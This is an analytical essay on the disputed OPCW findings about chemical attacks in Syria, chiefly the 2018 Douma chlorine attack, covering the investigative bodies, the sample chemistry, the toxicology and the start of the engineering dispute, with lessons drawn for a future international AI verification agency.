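# Disputed findings on chemical attacks in Syria, and what they mean for an international AI verification agency

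## The bodies that investigated chemical attacks in Syria and what each could conclude

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. During the Syrian civil war its inspectors examined dozens of alleged gas attacks, and its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out several of them. The best known is the chlorine attack of 7 April 2018 on Douma, a city just outside Damascus, which killed 43 people. The Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad and its ally Russia rejected the findings and used papers leaked from inside the OPCW to dispute them.

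The dispute is also a precedent for artificial intelligence. An international agreement to limit AI development would probably need an agency to check whether states were complying. That agency might one day have to accuse a powerful state on technical evidence that few outsiders can assess, and the state would have strong reason to discredit it. Drawing lessons from Syria requires knowing which body concluded what, because no single body had the power to decide the whole matter.

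### The treaty, the organisation and the problem of chlorine

The Convention took effect in 1997. Each State Party (a country bound by the treaty) undertakes never to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, and to declare and destroy any it has. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of US air strikes, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin on 21 August killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, the belt of suburbs around Damascus. Syria deposited its instrument of accession on 14 September, and the treaty bound it from 14 October. Using chemical weapons was already illegal for Syria because, as the OPCW (2020) later pointed out, it had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare in 1968, and customary international law forbade such weapons too. UN Security Council Resolution 2118, adopted in September 2013, added a duty to give the OPCW "immediate and unfettered access" to sites and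 people.

Syria then declared a stockpile, and the OPCW oversaw its destruction, but the declaration was incomplete. In August 2026, nearly two years after Assad's fall, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW three organs. The highest is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote. The Conference elects the 41 members of the Executive Council from regional groups for two-year terms, and the Council runs the organisation's business between Conference sessions. The Technical Secretariat is the staff, including the inspectors, under a Director-General. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments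 promise not to try to influence them.

The Secretariat investigates, and the Council and the Conference judge. If the Secretariat has doubts about a state's compliance that it cannot resolve with that state, it must tell the Council. The Council can ask the state to correct the problem within a set time, refer the matter to the Conference, and in grave and urgent cases take it directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. No state has a veto in either OPCW organ. When the Conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, it waits 24 hours and then decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes.

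Most of the disputed Syrian cases concern chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water and factories use in large quantities. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with such substances by defining chemical weapons according to purpose. Under Article II, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains this rule, which is called the general purpose criterion. A chlorine cylinder at a water plant is therefore lawful, but the same cylinder is a chemical weapon if someone pushes it out of a helicopter over a town.

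Chlorine attacks are harder to prove than sarin attacks. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so finding it in a bomb crater is strong evidence of an attack. Chlorine compounds can have innocent sources, so an investigator has to show that reactive chlorine was present in a way those sources do not explain, and that someone released it to do harm.

### Use, attribution, non-compliance and guilt

On 25 March 2017 a cylinder came through the roof of the hospital in Ltamenah, a town in Hama province, and released chlorine. An event like that raises four questions: whether someone used a chemical as a weapon, who did it, whether a state thereby broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether a particular person is guilty of a crime. Different bodies answered, or could have answered, these questions, and an answer to one does not settle the next.

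According to the OPCW, the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) determines whether anyone used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria but does not identify who was responsible. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, announced the mission on 29 April 2014 after repeated reports of chlorine attacks. He relied on his general authority to uphold the Convention, and Syria accepted the mission. Its experts interview casualties, medical staff and witnesses, and examine the remains of munitions. They split their samples among designated laboratories, which have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests and work independently of one another.

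By early 2024 the FFM had reported on 74 alleged attacks. It found use or likely use in 20 of them: chlorine in 14, sarin in three and mustard agent in three. Some allegations came from the Syrian government, including one about an incident in the Al-Yarmouk district of Damascus on 22 October 2017. After investigating it, the OPCW (2024) announced that there were no reasonable grounds to determine that anyone had used toxic chemicals as a weapon.

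A finding by the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) that someone used chlorine as a weapon does not establish which side released it. Syria and Russia came to argue that opponents of the government had faked the Douma attack (the staging hypothesis). An FFM finding of use rules out a staging with no chemical attack, but not one in which opponents released real gas. The team that later investigated responsibility observed, in a footnote on its mandate, that a "false flag" attack carried out with an actual chemical weapon would itself be use under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

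The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) was the first body responsible for attribution, which means finding who carried out an act. The Security Council created it through Resolution 2235 on 7 August 2015, and the UN and the OPCW ran it together. Its mandate, as quoted in its own report, was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the perpetrators, organisers and sponsors of chemical attacks, along with anyone otherwise involved. It could investigate only incidents in which the FFM had found that chemicals were used, or likely used, as weapons.

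The JIM held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Syria responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It also found that Islamic State, the jihadist group also known as ISIL, had used chemical weapons at Marea on 21 August 2015 and at Um-Housh in September 2016. The OPCW's Conference listed these findings in its decision of 27 June 2018, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*. By then the JIM no longer existed, because Russia had vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017.

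The Conference passed that decision in a contested vote, giving the OPCW's own Secretariat the job of attribution. The Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in June 2019. The IIT takes cases in which the FFM has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and on which the JIM issued no report. The IIT's reports therefore don't cover Khan Shaykhun, which the JIM had already dealt with.

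The IIT reads the word "perpetrator" broadly, to cover individuals, groups, entities and governments that took part directly or indirectly. But the team has no power to compel anyone to hand over evidence, and Assad's government never let it into the country. When Santiago Oñate, then head of the IIT, presented the Douma findings to diplomats, he said that Syria had not replied to the team's requests and that the team had drawn no inference from the silence when it reached its conclusions (Oñate, 2023, *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*).

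### What "reasonable grounds" means

The IIT's standard of proof, which sets how sure it must be before it names anyone, is "reasonable grounds". The OPCW defined this in the first IIT report as requiring a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with other information, on which an "ordinarily prudent person" could reasonably believe that an individual or entity was involved. UN commissions of inquiry on Syria, Myanmar, North Korea and elsewhere have used the same standard.

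Judges at the International Criminal Court must find "reasonable grounds to believe" that a suspect committed a crime before they issue an arrest warrant, and they must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt before they convict. An IIT finding is thus closer to what justifies an arrest than to what justifies a prison sentence, but it is still much more than a suspicion. For Douma, the OPCW (2023) reported that the team had reviewed over 19,000 files, assessed 66 witness statements and considered data on 70 samples.

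The team has sometimes expressed more confidence than the standard requires. An ordinarily prudent person can believe something on reasonable grounds while a rival explanation remains open, but in the Ltamenah report the team described its conclusions as the only ones it could reasonably reach on the information as a whole. In the same report, it judged that attacks of this kind happen only on orders from the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces, though it could not establish the specific chain of command to the degree of certainty it required.

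The FFM used "reasonable grounds" for Douma too, but on the different question of whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon.

### Who decides that a state broke the treaty, or that a person is guilty

The power to make final findings of non-compliance belongs to the OPCW's policy-making organs, the Council and the Conference, not to the IIT. *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by The Trench, described the Ltamenah report as the first time the Secretariat had formally charged a State Party with breaking the ban on use. That is a fair description of the report's political weight, but it overstates the report's legal effect, since the team had expressly confined itself to facts and left the question of compliance to others.

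The Council took up that question in July 2020. In the decision reported by HSToday, it condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons at Ltamenah and concluded that this use established "by direct implication" that Syria had failed to declare and destroy its whole arsenal. The Conference had reasoned the same way in 2018 from the JIM's findings. A state that drops sarin in 2017 cannot have given up all its sarin in 2014. The inference is weaker for chlorine, which a state can buy on the open market shortly before using it.

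On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW, including its vote. The Oman Observer reported that the motion passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. It was the first such sanction the organisation had imposed on a member, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The Conference could not expel Syria, because Article VIII forbids depriving a State Party of its membership. The suspension outlasted Assad's government, and the Council lifted it by consensus on 9 July 2026. DW quoted the reason given as a "significant change in circumstances".

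Attributing an attack is also different from finding a state non-compliant. A state may violate the Convention without carrying out any attack, for instance by failing to investigate or punish chemical weapons use on its territory. Conversely, an armed group such as Islamic State, which never joined the Convention, can carry out an attack without breaching the treaty as a State Party, although the laws of war bind armed groups as well.

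Only national or international courts can decide criminal guilt. The Conference ordered the Secretariat to share its material with the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, a UN body that the General Assembly created in December 2016 to collect evidence and prepare case files on crimes in Syria. That body is not a court either. A prosecutor could start from an IIT report but would still have to prove each element of the crime against a named defendant.

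### The five reports of the IIT

By January 2026 the IIT had published five reports. The dates below come from the fifth (OPCW, 2026), which lists the earlier ones.

| Place | Date of attack | Date of report | Agent | Party blamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ltamenah | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | Sarin on 24 and 30 March; chlorine on 25 March | Syrian Arab Air Force |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | 12 April 2021 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force |
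| Douma | 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force |
| Marea | 1 September 2015 | 22 February 2024 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | 21 January 2026 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force |

Douma was by far the deadliest of the attacks that the IIT attributed to the air force. The team counted at least 16, 30 and 60 people affected on the three days of attacks at Ltamenah. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021) reports that at least 12 people were affected at Saraqib. At Kafr Zeita, the team named 35 injured people and found that the gas had affected dozens more.

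The IIT's Marea report stands out because it blamed an enemy of the Syrian government. The IIT concluded that Islamic State had fired sulfur mustard, a blister agent, in modified artillery shells, and that no one else had the means to do so. (This was not the Marea attack of 21 August 2015, which the JIM had already attributed to Islamic State.) The finding is weak evidence against the accusation that the team existed only to find the Syrian government guilty, because no government had an interest in defending Islamic State and blaming it did the OPCW no political harm.

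The Kafr Zeita investigation was the first in which the IIT had Syria's cooperation. After Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, the new authorities gave the team full access to the country and documents about the attack. In October 2026 Nidal Sheikhani, the head of a Syrian documentation centre, described a further handover to the OPCW of about 100,000 documents on the old chemical programme, along with lists of witnesses that the IIT had requested. His account appeared in a Syrian state news agency report, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). It comes from a party with an obvious interest in the old government's guilt, and how much the documents prove about individual attacks will depend on what the OPCW finds in them.

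### Douma, in order

Douma lay in eastern Ghouta, an enclave that government forces had besieged since April 2013. In February 2018 the Syrian army, with Russian support, began a full assault on the enclave. Talks with Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that held Douma, broke down on 6 April.

- **7 April 2018.** In the evening, during heavy bombardment, reports emerge of a chemical attack at two places in the city. Investigators later call them Location 2, a residential building with a chlorine cylinder on its roof, and Location 4, a building where a second cylinder lay on a bed.
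- **8 April 2018.** Jaysh al-Islam agrees to surrender. Government forces and Russian military police then take control of Douma.
- **14 April 2018.** The United States, Britain and France bomb Syrian government sites that they link to chemical weapons. The FFM team arrives in Damascus the same day.
- **17 April 2018.** A UN security team scouting the route into Douma comes under fire, and the inspectors' visit is delayed.
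- **21 and 25 April 2018.** The FFM visits the two sites.
- **6 July 2018.** In an interim report the FFM finds no trace of nerve agents. It does find chlorinated organic chemicals, and its work on the cylinders continues.
- **1 March 2019.** In its final report the FFM finds reasonable grounds that someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine and was likely molecular chlorine, the gas itself.
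- **May 2019.** An internal OPCW paper by the inspector Ian Henderson, the Engineering Assessment, leaks; Henderson had judged that the cylinders were probably placed by hand.
- **27 January 2023.** The IIT finds reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped both cylinders, and that the gas at Location 2 killed 43 people.

The FFM's final report assessed it as "possible" that the cylinders were the source of the chlorine, which is more cautious than many later accounts of the report. The IIT worked on the case for nearly two more years and concluded that the cylinders were the source and that a helicopter had dropped them.

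The three Western governments bombed Syria a week before any OPCW inspector visited either location. They acted on their own assessments, and the OPCW had not yet made any finding on Douma. From then on, people would also read whatever the FFM reported as a judgment on whether the air strikes were justified.

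## Chemical samples and symptoms: was chlorine gas released in Douma?

Any chlorine gas released in Douma would have disappeared by the time inspectors entered. Chlorine reacts with almost everything it touches. With water, including moisture in the air, it forms hydrochloric acid and hypochlorous acid (Cl₂ + H₂O → HCl + HOCl). Sunlight also breaks it down, so a cloud disappears within hours. Exposure also leaves little trace in the body. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), several known markers of exposure return to normal within one to three days, although studies have detected others after seven to ten.

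Investigators therefore look for what the gas leaves behind. Chlorine atoms can attach to organic molecules in wood, concrete, paint and cloth, and some of the resulting compounds last far longer than the gas. Finding them shows that something containing reactive chlorine touched the object, but not that it was a gas, because household bleach (a solution of sodium hypochlorite) leaves some of the same compounds. Much of the scientific argument over Douma is about whether such compounds can show that the source was chlorine gas.

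### What the inspectors collected

The FFM reached Location 2, the building with a cylinder on its roof, 14 days after the attack, and Location 4, where a second cylinder lay on a bed, 18 days after. Russian military police secured both sites, and Syrian officials were present while the inspectors took and sealed their samples. The OPCW lists 44 samples from Location 2 and 20 from Location 4, including surface wipes, concrete rubble, wood, fabric and paint flakes.

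The inspectors asked to enter a ground-floor apartment at Location 2 where videos had shown several bodies, but they did not get in. In the videos, the front door hung off its hinges. By the time of the visit, someone had rehung and locked it, and the Syrian officials said they could not force it open. The FFM team recorded this in June 2018 in the first draft of its interim report, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018). The draft later leaked.

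Two designated laboratories analysed a selection of the samples. On 24 May 2018 the FFM gave Syria portions of the samples so it could run its own tests. The IIT later re-examined the laboratories' data on 68 samples connected with the two buildings and had two more analysed, bringing the total in its report to 70.

Russian control of the area bears on the staging hypothesis. Russian television showed Russian officers visiting Location 2 on 9 April. Anyone planting chemicals in the building before that visit would have had less than two days to do it, partly under bombardment.

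### Why the chemists concluded that it was gas

The laboratories found chlorinated compounds at both locations and no nerve agents. In the first draft, the FFM team listed six substances that could have left such compounds, without choosing among them: chlorine gas, phosgene, cyanogen chloride, hydrochloric acid, hypochlorous acid and bleach.

In its final report, the FFM ruled out phosgene and cyanogen chloride because they break down into hydrochloric acid, which does not add chlorine to phenols (a family of ring-shaped molecules), and the laboratories had found chlorinated phenols. It ruled out bleach because its inspectors saw no bleach stains at either site, and because the chandelier, bedside lamps, pipes and drawer handles at Location 4 had all corroded. That left chlorine gas or hypochlorous acid, and since the acid forms when the gas meets water, the OPCW concluded that the gas had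 probably come first. The argument against bleach is weak, since missing stains in a bombed building two weeks later don't prove much.

The IIT hired a chemist who had not worked on the case and built a better argument from the phenols. Phenol contains a ring of six carbon atoms. Reactive chlorine attaches to the ring one atom at a time, producing monochlorophenol, dichlorophenol, trichlorophenol and then tetrachlorophenol. Each chlorine atom draws electrons away from the ring, which makes the next one harder to add. Bleach can produce trichlorophenol, so finding trichlorophenol alone does not show whether the source was bleach or gas. The fourth atom is much harder to add, and according to the IIT, only chlorine gas at very high concentrations can add it.

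The IIT supports that last step by noting that it found no case in the scientific literature of bleach turning trichlorophenol into tetrachlorophenol. It describes no experiment in which a laboratory soaked similar concrete or cloth in bleach to see what formed. Such a test would have been cheap, and its result would have been harder to dismiss than an absence of published reports.

These are the samples on which the argument mainly rests:

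| Sample | Who collected it | Compounds found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location 2: concrete from the room under the cylinder | A third party | Trichlorophenol, tetrachlorophenol |
| Location 2: concrete from the edge of the roof crater | FFM | Trichlorophenol |
| Location 2: concrete from across the street | FFM | Monochlorophenol, dichlorophenol |
| Location 2: concrete 20 metres west of the entrance | FFM | No reportable chlorinated phenols |
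| Location 2: conifer wood from the basement | FFM | Bornyl chloride, trichlorophenol |
| Location 4: pillow cover from the bed | FFM | Trichlorophenol, tetrachlorophenol |
| Location 4: paint from the wall behind the bed | FFM | Tetrachlorophenol |
| Location 4: conifer wood from under the cylinder | FFM | Bornyl chloride, trichlorophenol |

At Location 2, the chlorination falls with distance. The phenols carry up to four chlorine atoms in the room under the cylinder, three at the crater's edge and one or two across the street. A heavy gas pouring through a hole in the roof and thinning out as it spreads would produce this pattern.

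The conifer wood provides separate evidence because chlorine gas can, by itself, leave two chemical markers in it. The gas forms hydrochloric acid and hypochlorous acid when it meets moisture. Hydrochloric acid turns alpha-pinene, a compound in conifer resin, into bornyl chloride, and hypochlorous acid turns phenols in the wood into trichlorophenol. Hydrochloric acid alone would leave only bornyl chloride, and bleach alone would leave only trichlorophenol. The OPCW called the pair a "chlorine signature" and found it at both buildings.

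The IIT's chemist said that nobody had reported this signature in the literature before the attack, and that it became common knowledge only through the Douma investigation. Someone staging an attack in April 2018 therefore could not easily have known to fake it, but other scientists had also had little time to look for exceptions.

A designated laboratory then measured how heavily the gas had affected each piece of wood by exposing it to concentrated chlorine again. Wood that has already reacted with a lot of chlorine has few unreacted phenols left, so a second exposure produces little additional trichlorophenol. Trichlorophenol rose fivefold in the most exposed pieces and a hundredfold in the least exposed. The most exposed pieces came from floor height, in the room under the cylinder and in the basement, while those from about two metres up had been less exposed. Chlorine gas is 2.5 times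 as heavy as air and collects near the floor, so it would produce this pattern.

Two further pieces of evidence do not depend on organic chemistry. The FFM collected a copper wire hanging from a ceiling at Location 2 but did not have it analysed. A forensic laboratory later examined it for the IIT and found that its green coating matched copper exposed to chlorine gas, not natural or salt corrosion. A video filmed about an hour after the attack, with metadata verified by the IIT, also shows frost on the rooftop cylinder. Liquefied gas chills its container as it escapes, so the frost suggests that liquefied gas had recently escaped from the cylinder.

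### Could someone have faked it with bleach?

In one version of the staging hypothesis, opponents of the government put empty cylinders in the buildings and doused the surroundings with bleach. The IIT's chemist worked out what that would have required.

At Location 2, the stagers would have had to apply solutions of several strengths, each at the right distance from the cylinder, and find a way to corrode a wire on the ceiling. At Location 4, they would have had to treat the walls repeatedly and soak the bedding. Soaking would probably have washed away most of the evidence it created, because bleach is alkaline and dissolves chlorinated phenols. They would have had to treat the wood with one chemical, wait, rinse it thoroughly and then apply the other. Mixing acid with bleach does release chlorine gas, but too little, the chemist thinks, to explain the results. The stagers also could not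 have known which objects the inspectors would pick.

It is hard to believe that anyone did all this in a besieged city under bombardment. The IIT found no evidence that anyone had, and said that neither Syria nor any other state had supplied any such evidence. It remains possible that someone staged the attack with real chlorine.

### Could the compounds have come from pesticides?

Tetrachlorophenol can also come from pesticides. Those based on pentachlorophenol, a phenol with five chlorine atoms, contain 5 to 10 per cent tetrachlorophenol as an impurity, and people have used them to protect outdoor timber such as utility poles from fungus. If someone had used such a product in the two buildings, the tetrachlorophenol would be unrelated to the attack.

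The IIT answered that the main ingredient, pentachlorophenol, was missing. The laboratories found none in any sample from Location 2, and at Location 4 they found tetrachlorophenol without it. The team knew of no process in a residential building that would destroy the pentachlorophenol but leave the impurity. General contamination of the neighbourhood should also have appeared in the concrete 20 metres from the entrance, but it did not.

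The FFM's results for dust from the tunnel leading to Douma's main hospital fit this answer badly. Its final report lists trichlorophenol and tetrachlorophenol there, along with three insecticides and a weedkiller, but not pentachlorophenol. Drifting gas may explain this, since the tunnel's entrance is only about 50 metres from Location 2 and witnesses described a yellow-green cloud near it. Otherwise, Douma had a source of tetrachlorophenol that the IIT did not identify. The team's analysis is otherwise careful, but they should have included this sample in their discussion of chlorinated phenols.

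### Low concentrations, few controls and a late-documented sample

Critics stressed that the laboratories had found the chlorinated compounds only at low concentrations. This point was easy to press because, in a second draft of the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), officials had cited "high levels" of these compounds and called the cylinders their likely source. On 22 June 2018, Inspector B, one of the two former staff members at the centre of the Douma dispute, protested in an email that the new version misrepresented the facts by leaving some of them out. The email is reproduced in A Closer Look on Syria's *Leaked OPCW email*. The OPCW (2018) dropped "high levels" from the published interim report, which mentioned only "various chlorinated organic chemicals".

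Low concentrations alone do not count against a gas release. The amount of product left on a piece of concrete after two weeks depends on the amount of gas, how much phenol the concrete contained, and how well the products lasted. The second exposure of the wood is therefore useful because it measures how much of the available phenol had already reacted, rather than how much product survived.

The objection becomes serious when combined with another, about background samples. If ordinary Syrian homes contain small amounts of these compounds, for instance from tap water or cleaning products, then finding small amounts in Douma is weak evidence that chlorine gas was released. In an annex to its final report, the FFM noted that many chlorinated organic compounds exist in the natural background and that control samples from unexposed places were therefore important. But in the report's summary,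 it described the compounds it had found as "not naturally present in the environment".

The IIT partly fixed this problem. It relied on compounds with no natural source, and it used the FFM's sample from 20 metres west of the entrance as a control. But that control was a single piece of concrete from the same street as the attack, and the team describes no control from an unaffected home for wood, fabric or paint. The fourfold-chlorinated phenol and the paired wood markers are less vulnerable to the objection than the simpler compounds, since everyday bleach should not produce them. Still, a dozen samples from unaffected apartments elsewhere in Douma would have been stronger evidence than this reasoning.

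The only sample with tetrachlorophenol from the building where people died is concrete from the room under the cylinder. A third party collected it on 8 April 2018, and it first reached a designated laboratory on 24 July. The OPCW says the IIT was able to reconstruct the chain of custody for those three and a half months, but reconstructing a record afterwards is weaker than sealing a bag in front of witnesses, as the FFM did with its own samples.

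The timber that showed heavy exposure in the same room has a similar problem. The IIT says the FFM collected it, but a table in the leaked second draft lists it among samples that witnesses handed over.

If a sceptic sets both aside, the FFM's own samples from Location 2 still include the trichlorophenol at the crater, the paired markers in the basement wood, the heavily exposed basement partition and the copper wire. At Location 4 the FFM collected the tetrachlorophenol samples itself, with Syrian officials present. The case for gas still holds, but at Location 2 it then rests more on the wood and the wire than on the phenol argument that the IIT emphasised most.

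The two laboratories also reported different results. One found tetrachlorophenol in the pillow cover, while the other reported only traces of explosive and no chemicals on the Convention's control lists. Only one reported bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol in the basement wood, but both found bornyl chloride in the wood from under the cylinder at Location 4. Different methods may explain the differences, and a compound missing from one laboratory's list does not refute the other's detection. Still, several key results each come from only one laboratory.

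### Foam, rapid deaths and the toxicologists' doubts

The samples suggest that chlorine was in the building. Dissenters inside the OPCW had a stronger case when they questioned whether it killed the people there.

The first draft of the interim report, the version whose cutting Inspector B protested against, set out three difficulties:

- Many victims had thick foam at the mouth and nose. Witnesses said that it came on fast. Chlorine can fill the lungs with fluid (pulmonary oedema) and cause foaming, but the team understood this to be a late effect, and thought that a very high dose would kill before it developed.
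- The foam was white or cream. The team expected foam from damaged lungs to be pink with blood.
- Most of the 40 to 45 reported dead lay within a few metres of cleaner air. Chlorine stings and smells, so people should have fled it. Witnesses instead described victims running upstairs, towards the source.

The team wrote that rapid foaming and collapse would have suited a nerve agent better, but the laboratories had found none. It suggested that the victims might have been exposed to an undetected, highly toxic chemical or died from something other than chemicals, but said it had too little evidence for either explanation. A whistleblower known as Alex reportedly went further and said that the draft described a non-chemical event. *Leaked OPCW documents*, an account published in December 2019, rightly calls this claim misleading, since the draft left the question open.

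Outside specialists shared the doubts. In June 2018 four OPCW staff members showed a group of toxicologists photographs and videos of the victims. According to *The OPCW whistleblowing affair and the 'inimitable' Dr Whelan*, which draws on leaked minutes, the meeting lasted about an hour. The toxicologists questioned whether chlorine was responsible but could not suggest another chemical. The chief expert among them speculated that the bodies might have been arranged. The World Socialist Web Site (2019), an outlet that opposes the official account, quotes an email in which Marc-Michael Blum, then head of the OPCW's laboratory, wrote that this speculation arose mainly because the deaths did not seem to match chlorine.

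Autopsies might have settled the matter, but the FFM never examined a body, and its explanation changed over time. In the first draft the team wrote that it had stopped planning exhumations once the laboratories found no nerve agent, because the chance of finding useful evidence had become too small. In the final report it mentioned conditions Syria had set and the time that had passed. *Douma investigation* interprets the leaked minutes as showing that the team was following the toxicologists' advice. These reasons are compatible, but the changing explanation helped critics who believed that the OPCW feared what the graves would reveal. Blood from survivors could not replace autopsies, because the FFM obtained it in a neighbouring country more than a week after the attack, when most traces of chlorine would have gone. Syria also complained, in a note that the OPCW (2019) answered, that the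 team had collected biomedical samples without its experts' knowledge.

In September and October 2018 the FFM consulted toxicologists again. Its final report cites five of them and says the symptoms pointed to an inhaled irritant or poison, but that without autopsies the team could not tie them to a specific chemical. The FFM therefore did not use the symptoms to identify chlorine, but it did drop the first draft's discussion of why they might not fit chlorine. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, a critical review, says the FFM attributed everything to a chemical attack without considering any rival explanation. That criticism is fair for the medical part of the final report. The FFM's own criteria for establishing a cause included the absence of a likely alternative, but it did not go through the alternatives one by one.

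### The IIT's answer: a new toxicologist and two gas models

The IIT gave the medical evidence and anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist who had never worked on Douma. It also obtained two computer models of how gas would have spread through Location 2, built independently of each other.

The models offer a possible explanation for why nobody escaped. The stairwell was the only way out of the upper apartments, and the gas flowed down it. People on the floor directly under the cylinder had about 20 seconds before escape became almost impossible, and those one floor lower had about a minute. Within three minutes the concentration on every floor would have been lethal. An hour later it would have fallen almost to zero, which fits the accounts of rescuers who entered and did not develop life-threatening symptoms.

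The IIT explained that people ran upstairs because they had learned to do so in a chemical attack. This was the standard advice, since chlorine and sarin are heavier than air. They did not know that this time the gas was coming from the roof. Shelling had driven many of them into the basement and made the street dangerous.

On the foam, the IIT argued that chlorine forms acids on contact with moist tissue and that the resulting secretions may or may not be pink. Some of the secretions in the videos were pinkish or brown. The team put the chlorine concentration at 1,000 parts per million or more, and noted that people die within minutes at concentrations above 400 parts per million. Its toxicologist concluded that the accounts fitted a rapid release of a large dose.

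This answer is convincing on escape, but the models assume that the cylinder released chlorine quickly, so they show only that chlorine could have killed this way. The cylinder was large enough to hold the necessary quantity. Its capacity was 100 to 120 litres, and a full cylinder of that size contains more than 100 kilograms of liquefied chlorine. That becomes roughly 40 cubic metres of gas, enough to bring 40,000 cubic metres of air to 1,000 parts per million, many times the volume of a small apartment building. The speed of release matters more, and the IIT's account of the models gives no figure for it.

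The IIT's answer on the foam is weaker. It did not address the first draft's claim that a very high dose kills before foam can form, and its chapter on symptoms does not mention the toxicologists' meeting of June 2018. The claim may rest on a weak premise, since rescuers did not reach Location 2 until shortly after 21:00, well over an hour after the release. They could see that the victims had foamed at the mouth, but not how quickly the foaming had started. Still, it would have been better for the IIT to reply directly to the earlier experts than to rely on a new expert who disagreed with them.

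Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The laboratories found no other poison that could explain the deaths. Dust and smoke from the bombing probably account for some of the milder hospital cases, as the IIT's toxicologist accepted, but they are unlikely to cause the foam, constricted pupils and discoloured skin seen in others. The Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of critics, suggested that rebels had killed captives and arranged their bodies. The IIT saw no wounds in the images, and the stiffness of the bodies on the morning of 8 April was consistent with death the previous evening. This does not rule out the theory, since stiffness cannot show where a person died, but nothing in the evidence supports it. The IIT counted 43 dead: 7 men, 17 women, 9 boys and 10 girls.

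The IIT acknowledged that none of the symptoms is exclusive to chlorine and that they may not be conclusive on their own. Identifying the gas therefore depends on the chemical samples, and the medical evidence is compatible with them.

### What Russia did not contest

Russia, the state with the most expertise on the accused side, disputed that the cylinders had fallen from an aircraft but did not contest that they may have held chlorine. Because Russia's position did not depend on the argument about bleach and pesticides, much of that argument is less important than its prominence in the public debate suggests.

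Chemical samples cannot settle the remaining disagreement, which is whether the cylinders were dropped from a helicopter or carried up the stairs and opened. Both would leave the same compounds in the wood and concrete. To distinguish between the two possibilities, investigators had to examine the dents in the steel and the holes in the roofs.

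## The engineering dispute: were the cylinders dropped or placed?

The FFM team that visited Douma wrote in the first draft of its interim report, which Bellingcat (2020) reproduces, that specialists in metallurgy and structural engineering would have to assess what it had seen. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked at the scene, concluded in his Engineering Assessment of 27 February 2019 that someone had probably placed both cylinders by hand. But three outside experts hired by the FFM judged that the damage fitted cylinders falling onto the roofs. The IIT commissioned new models and physical tests, and in 2023 it agreed with the outside experts.

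Most of the dispute is about how fast the cylinders were moving when they hit. A heavy steel cylinder must hit a concrete roof at some minimum speed to break it, and engineers can calculate the height of a fall from the impact speed.

### The two roofs

At Location 2 the cylinder lay on a roof terrace, with its nose over a crater that measured 66 by 50 centimetres and opened into the room below. The steel reinforcing bars in the concrete had bent down into that room, so the force had come from above. The cylinder's valve had broken off. The corner of the wall and roof above the terrace was also damaged, which later became important in the dispute.

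At Location 4 the hole was much larger, 166 by 105 centimetres, and opened into a top-floor bedroom. The cylinder still had its valve and lay on a bed that was not under the hole. A water tank on the roof stood right beside the hole and appeared undamaged. Nobody saw a hole in the bedroom floor, although debris covered part of the floor.

Each cylinder was 140 centimetres long and 35 centimetres wide. The one on the bed sat in a steel frame with wheels, lifting lugs and three tail fins, and a similar frame lay mangled on the terrace at Location 2. The IIT's trajectory expert estimated that a cylinder in its frame was 167.5 centimetres long, measured 75 centimetres across the fins and weighed 297 kilograms when full. According to the OPCW, the same kind of frame had appeared at Ltamenah, Saraqib and Kafr Zeita, and its design suits an aircraft because the wheels help a crew roll the load and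 there is no fourth fin to scrape the cabin floor. But the design only shows what the cylinders were built for. An armed group could have salvaged one from an earlier attack, and the IIT did not treat the frames as decisive.

The inspectors did not see either scene as it was on the first night. They compared the scene at Location 2 with earlier videos and found that someone had moved the cylinder several times and removed the frame (OPCW, 2019). At Location 4, someone appeared to have cleaned a white powder off the cylinder.

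### Henderson's argument

For Location 2 Henderson compared two hypotheses, which the World Socialist Web Site (2019) summarised: either the cylinder fell from an aircraft and made the hole, or someone placed it beside a hole that already existed. The OPCW and Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* both go through his reasoning, which ran as follows:

1. An aircraft would have released the cylinder from at least 500 metres.
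2. In simulations of a fall from that height, the cylinder goes right through the terrace floor.
3. The real cylinder stopped at the hole. A simulation could reproduce the damage, but only at a much lower speed.
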